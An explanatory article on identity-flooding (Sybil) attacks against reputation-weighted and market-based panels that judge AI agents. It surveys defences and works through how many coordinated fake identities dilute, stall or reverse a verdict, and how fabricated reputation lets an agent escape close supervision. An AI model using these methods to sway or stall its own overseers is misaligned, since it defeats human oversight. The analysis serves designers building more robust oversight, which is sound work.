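# Resisting identity flooding in market-based and reputation-weighted oversight of AI agents

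## Judges weighted by earned credit, and why new identities are cheap

AI agents are programs, usually built around a language model, that plan and carry out tasks with little human direction. Somebody has to judge what they do, such as whether a code change is safe to merge or whether a payment followed its instructions. Some oversight designs use a panel of judges, who may be people or AI models, and give each judge a weight, meaning a share of influence on the combined verdict. The weight depends on the judge's credit, a record of past accuracy that the system keeps either as a reputation score or as winnings in a betting market.

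Credit attaches to an identity, meaning the account, key or name under which a judge takes part. One party can hold many identities, and if new ones are very easy to create, that party can gain more influence than a single identity would give it. Computer scientists call this identity flooding a Sybil attack. It is an old problem in computer security, and it gets worse when the judges are software.

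### Why accurate judges should count for more

The case for pooling verdicts goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* states in modern form. If each judge is independently right with the same probability, above one half, then the chance that a majority is right rises with the (odd) number of judges and approaches certainty as that number grows without limit.

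The effect is large even for mediocre judges. Three independent judges who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority about 65% of the time, and 101 of them do so about 98% of the time. But independence is a strong assumption, because judges who never talk to each other still err together if they all read the same misleading report.

Condorcet assumed that all judges are equally accurate. When their accuracies differ, and the designer knows each judge's accuracy p, the best rule is a weighted majority in which each judge's weight is log(p/(1−p)), the logarithm of the odds that the judge is right. If a question has two answers that are equally likely beforehand, a "yes" from a judge with accuracy p is p/(1−p) times as probable when the truth is yes as when it is no. If the judges are independent, these ratios multiply, and logarithms turn the product into a sum. The answer with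 the greater total weight is therefore the one the votes make more probable. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2025) builds on this result.

A judge with accuracy 0.9 gets a weight of log 9, or about 2.20, and a judge with accuracy 0.6 gets log 1.5, or about 0.41. The ratio is about 5.4 to 1, so it takes six judges at 0.6 to outvote one at 0.9. Abramowitz and colleagues give the example of a panel of five with accuracies of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The best judge's weight exceeds that of the other four combined, so the panel follows that judge and is right 90% of the time. An unweighted majority vote of the same five is right 82% of the time.

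Under this rule, a judge's best weight doesn't depend on who else sits on the panel, and a judge who only flips coins gets a weight of zero. A thousand coin-flippers could join without changing the panel's decision, provided the designer knew they were flipping coins.

In practice nobody knows p, so the designer has to estimate it from past verdicts. Each estimate is tied to an identity, regardless of who controls it. Six identities with an estimated accuracy of 0.6 each therefore outvote the judge at 0.9, even when one party runs all six and they represent only one opinion.

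### Two ways of keeping credit

Suppose a judge approves a code change, and a later test settles whether the change was safe. How the result affects the judge's credit depends on how the system tracks credit.

*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) uses reputation scores in a protocol that AI agents follow to decide what to accept into a shared knowledge base. The formula comes from the older Beta Reputation System. Each identity has two counts, a for good outcomes and b for bad ones, both starting at 1, and its score is a/(a+b). A judge with counts of 18 and 2 has a score of 0.90. If the test shows that the code change was safe, a rises to 19 and the score to 19/21, about 0.905. If the change was unsafe, b rises to 3 and the score drops to 18/21, about 0.857. A newcomer's score moves much faster because there is less history to outweigh, so one correct verdict raises it from 1/2 to 2/3.

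That starting score of 1/2 is harmless as an estimate of accuracy but too generous as a weight. Using the raw score as the weight would give a newcomer more than half the influence of a judge at 0.9. Converting scores to log-odds gives the newcomer zero weight on its first verdict, but one lucky guess raises that weight to log 2, about 0.69, which is more than the weight of a judge with a long and honest record at 0.6. Johnson's remedy is to hold every newcomer at a small fixed minimum weight until it has taken part often enough.

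Johnson tested reputation weighting in a simulation with 100 agents, some of them unreliable or hostile. Weighting votes by reputation raised precision (the share of accepted items that deserved acceptance) by 3.2 percentage points under moderate adversity and by 6.9 points under heavier adversity, which is decent evidence that the weighting is worth keeping. However, an agent's score rises when its vote agrees with the panel's final decision, and there is no outside check on whether that decision was right. Johnson concedes that the argument for the system's stability is therefore circular, because honest agents end up with higher scores only if they already hold most of the weight. A party that captured the majority would raise its own identities' scores even when their votes were wrong.

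In a market, a trader's credit is their wealth. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) proves that if each trader stakes the fraction of their wealth that maximises its long-run growth (Kelly betting), the market price is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth.

Suppose judge A holds 60 tokens and gives the code change a 0.9 probability of being safe, while judge B holds 40 tokens and gives it a 0.4 probability.

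- The price settles at 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70, which serves as the panel's verdict.
- A thinks the price too low and stakes two thirds of A's wealth, 40 tokens, on "safe". B thinks it too high and stakes three sevenths of B's wealth, about 17 tokens, on "unsafe".
- If the test shows that the change was safe, A's wealth grows by the factor 0.9/0.70, to about 77 tokens, and B's shrinks by the factor 0.4/0.70, to about 23.
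- If the change was unsafe, the factors are 0.1/0.30 for A and 0.6/0.30 for B, which leaves A with 20 tokens and B with 80.

The total stays at 100. A judge's influence on the next question equals that judge's current share of the total, so accurate forecasters gain influence without anyone computing a score. Beygelzimer and colleagues also show that over any sequence of questions, even one that an adversary picks, the market's total logarithmic loss (a penalty for confident errors) exceeds that of the best single trader by at most ln(1/w), where w is that trader's initial share of the wealth. If 100 traders start with equal wealth, this limit is about 4.6.

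A reputation score needs a starting value, so a newcomer gets some standing by default. In a market, a newcomer has no influence unless somebody supplies the tokens, either the entrant or an operator who wants to encourage participation. If the operator hands out free tokens, the market has the same weakness as the score.

### The Sybil attack

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur defined the term as the forging of multiple identities by one participant in a distributed system. The name alludes to a book about a woman with multiple personalities. Douceur had in mind networks that copy a file or a calculation to several remote machines so that one bad machine can do no harm. The copies give no protection if all the machines are actually the same one.

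A participant in a network receives only messages. To find out whether two identities belong to different parties, it can rely on a trusted authority, run its own tests, or take the word of others. Douceur examined what the last two methods could achieve without a trusted authority.

Direct tests have to require something that one party couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard computational puzzles in the time it takes to solve one. A party with fifty times the resources of the weakest honest participant can then pass as fifty participants. If the tests don't all run at the same moment, there is no limit on how many identities a party can claim, because it can use one machine to pass the test for each identity in turn.

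Vouching works no better. If the system admits any identity that q existing members vouch for, a group of colluders with q accepted identities can vouch for as many more as it wants. If 1,000 honest participants run their tests at different times and ten vouchers are required, even an attacker with the minimum resources can obtain 100 identities by presenting a different one to each group of ten.

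Douceur concludes that a system with no central authority can't rule out such attacks, because it can't generally guarantee that distinct identities belong to distinct parties. That guarantee would require, at the least, participants with nearly equal resources who all run their tests at the same moment, which Douceur considers unrealistic for a large network. The result doesn't cover systems that have a central authority, and Douceur points out that many rely on one implicitly. A storage network that identifies machines by their internet addresses depends on the body that allocates the addresses. A panel that admits one judge per paid account likewise depends on the payment system, and is only as safe as that system's checks.

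### When the judge is a program

A person who runs fifty accounts on a review site has to write fifty reviews and keep each account's story straight. Software removes most of that labour. Johnson puts the marginal cost of a new agent identity near zero, and warns that enough newcomers, each at the minimum weight, can outweigh the trusted members of a panel. A probation period helps little against an attacker who can leave thousands of idle programs waiting. Fabricated praise is also cheap. *AgentValve* (2026) cites a median fee of $0.0042 for posting a feedback record about an AI agent on one public blockchain. At that rate, ten thousand records would cost about $42.

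Punishment is also less effective against agents than against people. A ban hurts a person who spent years building a reputation under a name their friends know. Many agents keep no memory between tasks, and an owner can delete an agent and start an identical copy under a new key.

Copying causes trouble even without malice. A firm may run hundreds of instances of one model for ordinary business reasons, and their verdicts will tend to share the same mistakes, so the number of identities is a poor guide to the number of independent opinions. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, mention Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Security researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents there to only about 17,000 human principals, or nearly ninety agents per person. Reid and colleagues treat this as some evidence of fabricated identities,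 though the figure can't separate attackers from people who just like running a lot of agents.

### Proposals that rely on reputation

Several groups plan to oversee AI through markets and reputations, and the most ambitious plan is from Google DeepMind. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any task that people routinely do, might first appear as a patchwork of narrower agents that trade and delegate among themselves. Testing each agent separately could miss what the agents can do together. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose keeping such agents inside a controlled economy whose market rules form one layer of defence, alongside safety standards for single agents, live monitoring and outside regulation.

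Tomašev and colleagues require every agent, including those created by other agents, to have a unique, unforgeable cryptographic identifier in a central directory. The market admits an agent only after tying that identifier to the verified legal identity of its owner. Douceur's result depends on there being no central authority, and this scheme supplies one. But Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that whoever captured the directory could disable the safeguards or turn them into weapons.

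Tomašev and colleagues ask for a reputation system that is Sybil-resistant and manipulation-proof and reflects each agent's past performance. An agent that breaches trust should quickly lose its credentials. Before taking on high-consequence work, an agent should deposit a bond, which it forfeits if an independent AI overseer finds malice or negligence. AI judges would also rule on whether an agent had fulfilled a contract, and they want independent bodies to supply these judges and assess their performance strictly. They don't say how to combine the verdicts of several judges or how much weight to give a new judge. Verified ownership doesn't settle these questions by itself, since one person can own several companies and one company can run a thousand agents.

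Other proposals also rely on reputation or markets. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), an agent's reputation comes from a log of completed tasks and determines how closely it is supervised. Agents with low trust work under spending caps and mandatory oversight, while those with high reputations operate with minimal intervention, so a party that can manufacture a reputation can avoid close supervision. *Fortytwo* (2025) has a swarm of models rank one another's answers and weights each ranking by reputation. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) oversees language models through market making, in which models trade on whether a claim is true. There is agreement that such systems need Sybil resistance, but as of August 2026 Reid and colleagues could find no deployed reputation system that provided it.

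A party that can easily create identities can attack a panel that weights its judges by credit in four ways. It can dilute the panel by adding many newcomers, each of whom gets a little weight on entry, until the proven judges hold a much smaller share of the total. It can farm credit by having its identities build good records on easy questions, then use that credit to sway the one verdict it cares about. It can whitewash a bad record by dropping that identity and returning under a new one. And it can arrange mutual vouching, in which identities A, B and C report good dealings with identity D, so that D appears to have the approval of three unrelated parties.

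## Working out how far new identities can dilute a panel

A designer can calculate dilution before building anything. If the weights of the judges with a proven record (veterans, for short) add up to W, and m newcomers join with weight w each, the newcomers' share of the total is

mw / (W + mw).

A panel of 20 veterans with weight 5 each has a total weight of W = 100. If newcomers enter with weight w = 1, ten of them hold about 9% of the combined weight, 25 hold 20%, 100 hold half and 900 hold 90%. Each newcomer adds less to the group's share than the one before, so the first 100 take half the weight and the next 100 take only another sixth. To reach a share s, an attacker needs m = (W/w) × s/(1−s) newcomers. For a given s, this number depends only on the ratio W/w, so doubling everyone's weight, including the newcomers', changes nothing, while halving only the newcomers' weight doubles the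 number needed.

W should include only the veterans who answer the question, and they may be a small part of the panel. *The Sybil Attacks and Defenses* (2013), a survey, notes that an attacker needs only one more identity than the number of honest participants who vote on a given item. It estimates that in a recommendation system, fake identities equal to 1% of the honest users can be enough. Johnson's simulation assigned five reviewers to each item. Five veterans from the example have 25 points in total, so 26 newcomers outvote them even if all five agree.

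### From share to verdict

Suppose the panel votes on whether a code change is safe, the side with more points wins, and the right answer is "unsafe". Veterans with 80 of the 100 points vote "unsafe" and the rest vote "safe", which leaves a margin of 60 points. Each newcomer who votes "safe" reduces that margin by one point. Sixty newcomers produce a tie, and 61 reverse the verdict even though they hold only 38% of the panel's points.

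In general, the attacker needs more than M/w newcomers, where M is the veterans' margin. In the example, it takes 101 newcomers to outvote a unanimous panel but only 11 to outvote one split 55 to 45, and those 11 hold less than 10% of the total weight. An attacker therefore needs fewer newcomers on hard questions, where honest judges already disagree.

The margin varies from question to question, so the panel's accuracy falls gradually as newcomers join. The table below assumes that each veteran is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, and that every newcomer votes for the wrong answer. A tie counts as an error.

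| Coordinated newcomers | Their share of the weight | Verdicts the panel gets right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 99.7% |
| 20 | 17% | 97% |
| 40 | 29% | 80% |
| 60 | 38% | 41% |
| 80 | 44% | 7% |
| 100 | 50% | 0% |

Half the weight is too high a danger threshold, because the panel is never right once newcomers hold that much. With these numbers, the panel starts to answer "I don't know" at about 20 newcomers.

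 Between 20 and 80 newcomers, accuracy drops by 90 percentage points.

### Why coordination matters more than number

If the newcomers instead vote at random, each adds or subtracts one point, so their votes mostly cancel and typically leave a total of about the square root of m, in either direction. It would take 3,600 random voters for that total to typically match the margin of 60. They would hold 97% of the weight, yet the verdict would still be right about 84% of the time. With only 61 random voters, the verdict flips only if all of them vote the wrong way, a chance of one in 2^61. Measured as in the table, 100 random voters lower the panel's accuracy from 99.7% to 99.6%, while 100 coordinated newcomers lower it to zero.

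This changes if the newcomers share even a slight lean toward the wrong answer. If each votes wrongly with probability q, about M/(w(2q−1)) of them cancel the margin on average, which is 300 newcomers at q = 0.6 and 3,000 at q = 0.51. Shared errors have a similar effect even without a lean. If the votes of any two coin-flippers have a correlation of 0.1, about 185 of them add as much noise as 3,600 independent ones, so honest copies of one model can also swing a panel.

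The newcomers don't have to communicate, either. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests the algorithm that X uses to decide which volunteer-written notes to attach to misleading posts, running the public code on simulated data with 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters. The bad raters, each acting alone, rated unhelpful notes honestly but marked down helpful ones. Once they made up about 12% of the raters, the algorithm published only unhelpful notes.

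As a defence, X's algorithm drops raters whose ratings match the final outcome less than two thirds of the time. In the simulation, this filter caught most bad raters while they were fairly few, but it failed at the same 12% because the bad raters had by then shifted the consensus it uses as its standard. Truong and colleagues also tried raters who marked down only the good notes on one side of a political divide. These raters had to make up about 20% of the pool to suppress all their targets, but less when the honest raters were biased or polarised (about 5% in the worst case).

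I wouldn't apply the 12% figure to other panels, because the data are synthetic and the algorithm withheld roughly a third of the helpful notes even with no attackers present. The way the filter failed is relevant beyond this algorithm, because Johnson's reputation scores also depend on agreement with the panel.

### Letting the panel decline to decide

A panel can withhold its verdict when the margin is small. *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut, 2026) analyses such a rule for vehicles deciding whether a reported road hazard is real. Each vehicle weights reports by the senders' trust, acts only when the margin reaches a threshold, and otherwise waits for more reports. Since one report can shift the margin by at most its own weight, reversing a correct decision takes opposing reports with a combined weight of at least the margin plus the threshold, while stalling it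 takes just over the margin minus the threshold. Abasıkeleş-Turgut leaves Sybils out of the threat model, so only the arithmetic applies to identity flooding.

With a threshold of 20 points, the example panel needs 80 coordinated newcomers to reverse its verdict instead of 61, but 41 are enough to stall it. Whether the threshold is worthwhile depends on what happens while the panel is stalled. The delay does little harm if a payment stays on hold, but if the agent keeps running until the panel objects, an attacker only has to stall the panel to keep it running.

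A stricter version keeps the status quo unless a supermajority wants change. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) describes work by Shahaf and colleagues on how large that supermajority must be, given the share of Sybils among the voters. They found that honest voters can bring about change if Sybils make up at most a third of the voters.

A short calculation gives the same limit of one third. Let s be the Sybils' share of the weight. To stop the Sybils from forcing a change with the help of half the honest voters, the threshold has to be s + (1−s)/2, or (1+s)/2. The honest voters hold 1−s, so they can reach the threshold on their own only if s is at most one third. In the example, 50 newcomers hold a third of the weight. Approval then takes 100 of the 150 points, which the veterans can reach on their own only if they vote unanimously.

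### How the choice of rule changes the result

Many panels collect probabilities instead of votes. Suppose 16 of the 20 veterans put the chance that the code change is safe at 0.1, the other four put it at 0.9, and each newcomer reports the highest value the system accepts. The table shows how many newcomers it takes to push the combined result past 0.5. Weighted majority treats each report as a vote for the side it favours.

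| Rule | Newcomers needed | Their share of the weight | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted majority | 61 | 38% | Suddenly |
| Weighted median | 61 | 38% | Suddenly, from 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Weighted mean | 49 | 33% | Gradually |
| Sum of log-odds, reports kept between 0.01 and 0.99 | 29 | 22% | Gradually |
| Sum of log-odds, no limits | 1 | 1% | At once |

The weighted mean starts at 0.26 and moves a little with every newcomer, reaching 0.41 after 25. An operator who watches the mean can see the drift before the verdict changes, but anyone who acts on the exact probability gets a distorted figure from the first newcomer on. The betting market described earlier behaves the same way, because its price is a mean weighted by wealth.

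The weighted median is the value with half the weight on either side. Abasıkeleş-Turgut proves that it stays within the range of the honest reports as long as attackers hold less than half the total weight. If each honest judge has weight 5 and each attacker has weight 1, attackers reach that limit when they make up five sixths of the identities, or 100 newcomers against 20 veterans. However, the guarantee is weak when honest judges disagree. In the example, the honest reports run from 0.1 to 0.9, and the 61st newcomer moves the median from one end of that range to the other.

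The median also gives no protection on a question that no veteran has answered, since a single newcomer then sets the result. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proposes a modified median for such cases. It picks the value z that minimises z²/(2L) plus the sum of the distances between z and each report. The first term pulls the result towards a neutral score of zero, and a smaller L makes this pull stronger. The paper proves that no voter can move the result by more than L, so F malicious voters can move it by at most F × L. With L = 0.01, one newcomer alone on a question can shift the score by at most 0.01, and 100 newcomers can shift it by up to a full point. The result therefore shifts gradually as newcomers join, but an attacker can still shift it further by adding more identities.

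The sum of log-odds multiplies log(p/(1−p)) for each judge's probability p by the judge's weight and adds up the results. Dividing by the total weight gives logarithmic pooling, which gives confident reports more influence than an average does. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) compares the two on a pair of equally weighted experts who give an outcome a 99.9% chance and a 50% chance. The ordinary mean is about 75%, and the logarithmic pool is about 97%.

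That is sensible if the first expert is calibrated, meaning that things the expert calls 99.9% likely happen 99.9% of the time, but an attacker has no reason to be calibrated. Neyman and Roughgarden show that without this assumption, one extreme and wrong report can cause an unlimited loss. In the extreme case, a judge of any weight who gives an outcome zero probability forces the pooled probability to zero, which *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls the veto effect. Limiting reports to between 0.01 and 0.99 raises the number of newcomers needed in the example from 1 to 29, and limiting them to between 0.1 and 0.9 raises it to 61, the same as for a majority vote.

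As described earlier, log-odds can also serve as the weights in a yes-or-no vote. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) studies the case where the designer has to estimate each judge's accuracy from a record. A newcomer with one correct answer out of one has an estimated accuracy of 100%, so the formula gives them an infinite weight. For short records, the paper instead analyses a bounded weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half. This gives zero to a judge who is right half the time, but it gives the newcomer 0.5, more than the 0.4 it gives a veteran with 90% accuracy.

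The reputation score from the previous section, which starts every identity at 1/2, avoids infinite weights. If all 20 veterans score 0.9 and split 16 to 4, an attacker needs 39 identities with one correct verdict each to reverse the result. Attackers can also use identities with one wrong verdict. Their score of 1/3 gives these identities a negative weight, so their votes count in reverse, and attackers can have them vote against the outcome they want. A designer who uses this rule should replace negative weights with zero.

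### Floors and caps on weight

Since m and w enter the dilution formula only as a product, giving newcomers very little weight seems like an obvious defence. Johnson takes this approach and states as a lemma that a party with m identities gains at most about m × w_min more influence than it would have with one, where w_min is the floor weight of a newcomer. The proof sketch argues that every new identity enters at the floor, so m of them add m × w_min to a vote. To gain more weight, an identity has to earn promotion through work approved by reviewers outside the attacker's control, or attract trust from agents that administrators chose in advance.

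The lemma's arithmetic is correct, but it limits the influence of each identity, not of the party controlling them. Cutting the floor in the example from 1 to 0.01 raises the number of newcomers needed from 61 to 6,001, which is still few for someone who can create them with a script. Johnson concedes this limit for large m. The protocol also bars newcomers from reviewing until they have a sufficient record. If the bar applied to every vote, they would have no influence until then. The simulation didn't allow new agents to join, so it doesn't show how well these measures work.

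A cap on the weight of each identity has the same weakness. If the cap in the example is 5, a party with one identity can hold at most 5 points, but a party with 13 promoted identities holds 65, enough to overturn the 80-to-20 verdict alone. The cap even rewards splitting, because a judge whose record would earn 15 points without it loses 10 by working under one name and may lose none by spreading the same work over three. Johnson acknowledges this problem too. Capping the weight of a party would require knowing which identities belong to it, which is Douceur's problem again.

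### What to record

The designer should log the newcomers' share of the weight for every verdict, because turnout changes from one question to the next. Suppose each veteran's vote counts for five points and each newcomer's for one. Nine veterans vote "safe", eleven vote "unsafe", and 25 newcomers all vote "safe". The newcomers hold only 20% of the weight, but "safe" wins by 70 points to 55, when the veterans alone would have chosen "unsafe" by 55 to 45. Recounting each vote without the newcomers takes very little work, and a verdict that changes in the recount is a good candidate for human review.

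The log should also show how many identities it would take to reverse each verdict. Here it is 16, since removing 16 of the newcomers leaves 54 points against 55. This number can be small even in large systems. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks language models by users' votes on pairs of answers. Removing 0.003% of the votes, or three in every 100,000, changed which model came first. The method uses an approximation to find the most influential votes, then removes them and recalculates the ranking exactly. Every reversal it finds is therefore real, but it can miss some. Reversing the order of two models took fewer votes when their scores were closer.

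Finally, the designer should measure accuracy with and without newcomers, using questions whose answers come from outside the panel. Agreement with the panel's own verdicts is not a reliable test, as the failure of X's filter shows. Breaking the results down by topic also helps, because an overall average can hide much of the damage from a targeted attack. When Truong and colleagues simulated raters who attacked only one side's notes, the share of those notes that the algorithm published fell from about 20% to about 1%, while the rest were almost unaffected.

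## Choosing a guarantee: what Sybil-proofness can and cannot deliver

Logs and recounts reveal a flood of new identities only after it has reached the panel. It would be better to have a weighting rule under which extra identities don't pay. Most of the theory on such rules concerns networks whose members vouch for one another, so picture a panel in which judges can endorse other judges and a formula turns the endorsements into scores. A designer could ask the formula for any of these guarantees:

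- **No gain in score.** However many identities a party creates, none of them scores higher than the party's single identity would have.
- **No gain in rank.** None of them draws level with, or overtakes, somebody who used to stand above the party.
- **Bounded gain.** Extra identities may help, but their combined benefit stays under a limit set by something the party can't invent, such as real work done for honest participants.

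The guarantees on score and rank cover only the attacker's best identity. That suits a search engine, where a website's owner wants one page near the top. But a panel adds up weights, so a party with 100 mediocre identities can control the verdict even if none of them has gained score or rank. A Sybil-proof rule for a panel must therefore also limit the combined weight of an attacker's identities.

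### Why treating every identity alike fails

Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric reputation rule is Sybil-proof, apart from trivial rules that give everyone the same score. A rule is symmetric if scores depend only on the pattern of links, so that renaming the identities does not change their scores. Counting endorsements is symmetric, as is any formula that weights endorsements by the endorser's own score without favouring anyone at the start.

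The proof relies on an attacker's ability to copy the whole network. Suppose five judges have scores of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1, and the attacker is the judge with 1. The attacker creates five new identities, one to mirror each judge, and reproduces every endorsement among the originals. The network now has two identical halves, and the pattern of links doesn't distinguish the top judge from its copy, so a symmetric rule must give both the same score. The attacker, who previously owned only the lowest-ranked identity, now also owns one that ties for first place.

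This attack gives the attacker a majority of the panel's weight. The copied half of the network has the same total score as the original half, so the attacker holds half of all the weight, plus the weight of their original identity. If the scores stay as they were, that is 26 points out of 50. The attack needs only as many new identities as the network already has, and some invented endorsements. It doesn't work if the links record things an attacker can't fabricate, such as correct answers to questions that somebody outside the panel has checked.

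### Scores measured from a trusted starting point

Cheng and Friedman avoid this problem by giving up symmetry. The designer picks an identity to trust and measures every other identity's score relative to it. An attacker can still copy the whole network, but the copy of the trusted identity has no special status.

The standard example is maximum flow. Each endorsement is like a pipe with a limited capacity, and an identity's score is the largest amount that can flow to it from the trusted starting point. In the network below, T is the trusted starting point, A and B are honest judges, M is an attacker, and X is M's Sybil.

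| Endorsement | Capacity |
|---|---|
| T to A | 10 |
| T to B | 7 |
| A to B | 4 |
| A to M | 3 |
| B to M | 2 |
| M to X, and X to M (both invented) | 1,000 each |

A scores 10. B scores 11, with 7 arriving directly and 4 through A. M scores 5, with 3 arriving through A and 2 through B. The invented links don't change M's score, because everything that reaches M or X must pass through the two links from honest judges, which can carry only 5 in total. A set of links that separates the start from the target is called a cut, and the maximum flow equals the capacity of the cut with the smallest capacity. M could raise the invented capacities to a million, or add a thousand more identities behind the cut, and would still score 5. To raise its score, M has to persuade T, A or B to extend more trust.

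But X also scores 5, as would every further Sybil that M endorses. If the panel uses these scores as weights, M alone holds 5 of 26 points, or 19%. M and X together hold 32%, ten such identities hold 70% and 100 hold 96%. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) makes this point about maximum flow, which passes Cheng and Friedman's tests of one Sybil at a time but fails when the Sybils' scores are added together.

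Making all identities draw on the same capacity fixes this. T can send out 17 units in total, and at most 5 of them can cross to the attacker's side, so M's identities together hold at most 29% of the weight, however many there are. But honest judges then have to share capacity too. If A endorses ten excellent newcomers whom nobody else knows, A and the newcomers must divide A's 10 units among themselves.

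Maximum flow also protects rank less well than it protects scores. Stannat and colleagues say it prevents gains in rank, which is correct for an attacker who only adds identities and links. But if A has a score of 10 and B has 11, A can overtake B by withdrawing its endorsement of B, which lowers B's score to 7. A second identity helps A disguise the withdrawal. The first identity keeps T's endorsement, and the second publicly endorses B but has no trust to pass on.

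### EigenTrust and its pre-trusted peers

EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed in 2003 to keep fake files out of file-sharing networks, also depends on a trusted start. It gives each peer a single score that the whole network uses. Simone, Škorić and Zannone (2012), in *Flow-based reputation*, write its formula as

r(next) = α Aᵀ r(current) + (1 − α) p.

Here r is the list of scores, and A records how each peer divides its trust among the others, in shares that add up to 1. At every step, peers pass on their scores in those proportions, and the system multiplies the result by α. The remaining 1 − α goes to the peers in p, the list of starting values. The calculation repeats until the scores settle.

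How well the rule resists flooding depends on p. Suppose α is 0.85 and 100 honest peers give 1% of their trust to an attacker's 900 Sybils, which endorse only one another. If p gives all 1,000 identities equal weight, the Sybils end up with about 91% of the total score. If p contains only honest pre-trusted peers, the Sybils get 5.4%, and adding more of them doesn't increase that share.

Unlike under maximum flow, an attacker can gain trust under EigenTrust by inventing links. An attacker with one identity who passes all trust back to honest peers would hold about 0.8% of the total. If the attacker adds one Sybil and the two identities endorse only each other, trust keeps circulating between them and the attacker's share rises to the full 5.4%. EigenTrust with well-chosen pre-trusted peers is therefore Sybil-tolerant but not Sybil-proof.

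It has other drawbacks as a way of weighting judges. The scores always add up to 1, so they rank the peers without showing whether any of them is good. The formula also replaces negative totals with zero. In an example from Simone and colleagues, a peer with 900 negative ratings and no positive ones gets the same local trust value, zero, as a peer with 200 of each. A judge with a terrible record would look no worse than a stranger, so they wouldn't need a new identity to escape it.

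### Why records of work are harder to protect

File-sharing peers do work for one another by uploading files, and a peer deciding whom to serve next wants to know who has contributed. Seuken and Parkes (2011), in *On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms*, explain why scoring these contributions is harder than rating websites. A report that B did work for A counts in B's favour and against A. A Sybil with a good score is also valuable, because it can collect work from other peers without lowering its owner's score. Panels share this second problem, since every identity with weight can vote.

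Seuken and Parkes proved that such a system is open to attack if it meets four conditions, each of which sounds reasonable:

- An identity with no recorded dealings has no effect on anyone else's score.
- Names don't matter, so that two identities with the same record get the same score from a given peer.
- A single favourable report from a known peer can lift a stranger above the default score.
- Nobody can benefit from making a false report.

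Suppose peer J has worked for peer I, and a stranger, K, now works for J. When J reports this, K's score with I rises, and we can assume it rises enough for I to do some work for K. J could instead create a Sybil, S, and file the same report about S, even though S has done nothing. Since scores don't depend on names, S gets the score K would have had, and I does work for S. J can repeat this with a new Sybil whenever the old one has used up its score.

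Cheng and Friedman's solution does not help here, because every score in this model is already measured from one peer's point of view. Seuken and Parkes call an attack strongly beneficial if it requires no work or if the ratio of work gained to work done can grow without limit, and weakly beneficial if that ratio stays bounded.

Stannat and colleagues found a flaw in this result. I believes J's reports only because J once did real work for I, and the 2011 proof doesn't count that work as part of the attack. If we count it, the attack is weakly beneficial at best. Seuken and Parkes agreed with the correction when Stannat and colleagues wrote to them.

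The impossibility returns under the stronger condition that adding a second Sybil beside the first doesn't lower the first one's score. One piece of real work can then support any number of Sybils. Maximum flow has this property, which is why M's 100 identities could each score 5 from links worth 5 in total.

Stannat and colleagues then reverse the condition to get a positive result. A rule resists strongly beneficial attacks, as measured by scores, if all the Sybils that one identity endorses together score no more than a single one would. The proof needs some further conditions:

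- A long chain of Sybils, each endorsing the next, has a finite total score.
- Nobody scores above zero without a path of recorded work leading back to the peer who is doing the scoring.
- Reaching an identity by several paths gives it no more than the sum of what each path would give alone.
- Trust passed along a path never exceeds that of its weakest link.

Many rules based on random walks through the network limit parallel and chained Sybils in this way. But they also give some honest participants lower scores than they deserve, because they cannot distinguish a judge who recommends ten good colleagues from one who recommends ten Sybils.

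A limit on scores also protects a panel only if influence is proportional to score. Suppose the attacker's identities can hold at most 5 points in total, but the panel gives a full vote to any identity with at least 0.1 points. The attacker can then split the 5 points among 50 identities and get 50 votes. Stannat and colleagues raise the same concern about personalised PageRank, a random-walk rule whose scores can't exceed 1. Under this rule, an attacker can still extract unlimited work by adding one Sybil and two very heavy links.

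### How much should an endorsement be worth?

*Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust* (Seuken and Parkes, 2014) examines how far trust should pass from one peer to another. If a peer J's recommendation can get help for everyone J recommends, no matter how many, strongly beneficial attacks are unavoidable, given the earlier assumptions about names, strangers and honest reporting. The system can stop those attacks by using up some of J's trust each time J's recommendation helps someone. But as long as J's recommendation can help even one stranger, J can use it to help one Sybil, so weakly beneficial attacks remain possible.

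A designer would like recommendations to count, honest reports never to hurt whoever makes them, and Sybils to bring no gain at all. Seuken and Parkes show that a system can have any two of these properties but not all three. One of their variants counts whatever an agent's recommended peers receive against that agent. This removes any benefit from recommending a Sybil, but an honest agent now loses by recommending a good newcomer and may prefer to keep quiet.

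In a credit network, a member who vouches for someone promises to pay if that person doesn't, so a member who vouches for their own Sybil is liable for its debts. Credit networks work where people already have reasons to trust each other, such as friendship or a business relationship. Operators of AI agents who have never dealt with one another may have no such ties.

Another option is to protect against a fixed number of Sybils. The 2011 paper describes a wrapper that recalculates each score with every group of up to K identities removed and keeps the lowest result. If the attacker has no more than K Sybils, one of these calculations excludes them all. This stops strongly beneficial attacks, provided an identity's influence on other scores is limited by the work it has done.

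Seuken and Parkes suggest the wrapper for cases where, for example, most people have one internet address at home and another at work. It suits software agents poorly. With 100 identities, each score takes 5,051 calculations at K = 2 and about 79 million at K = 5, yet an attacker can easily exceed the higher limit by creating a sixth Sybil. A newcomer also needs favourable reports from more than K others before any of those reports counts.

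### Voting when identities are free

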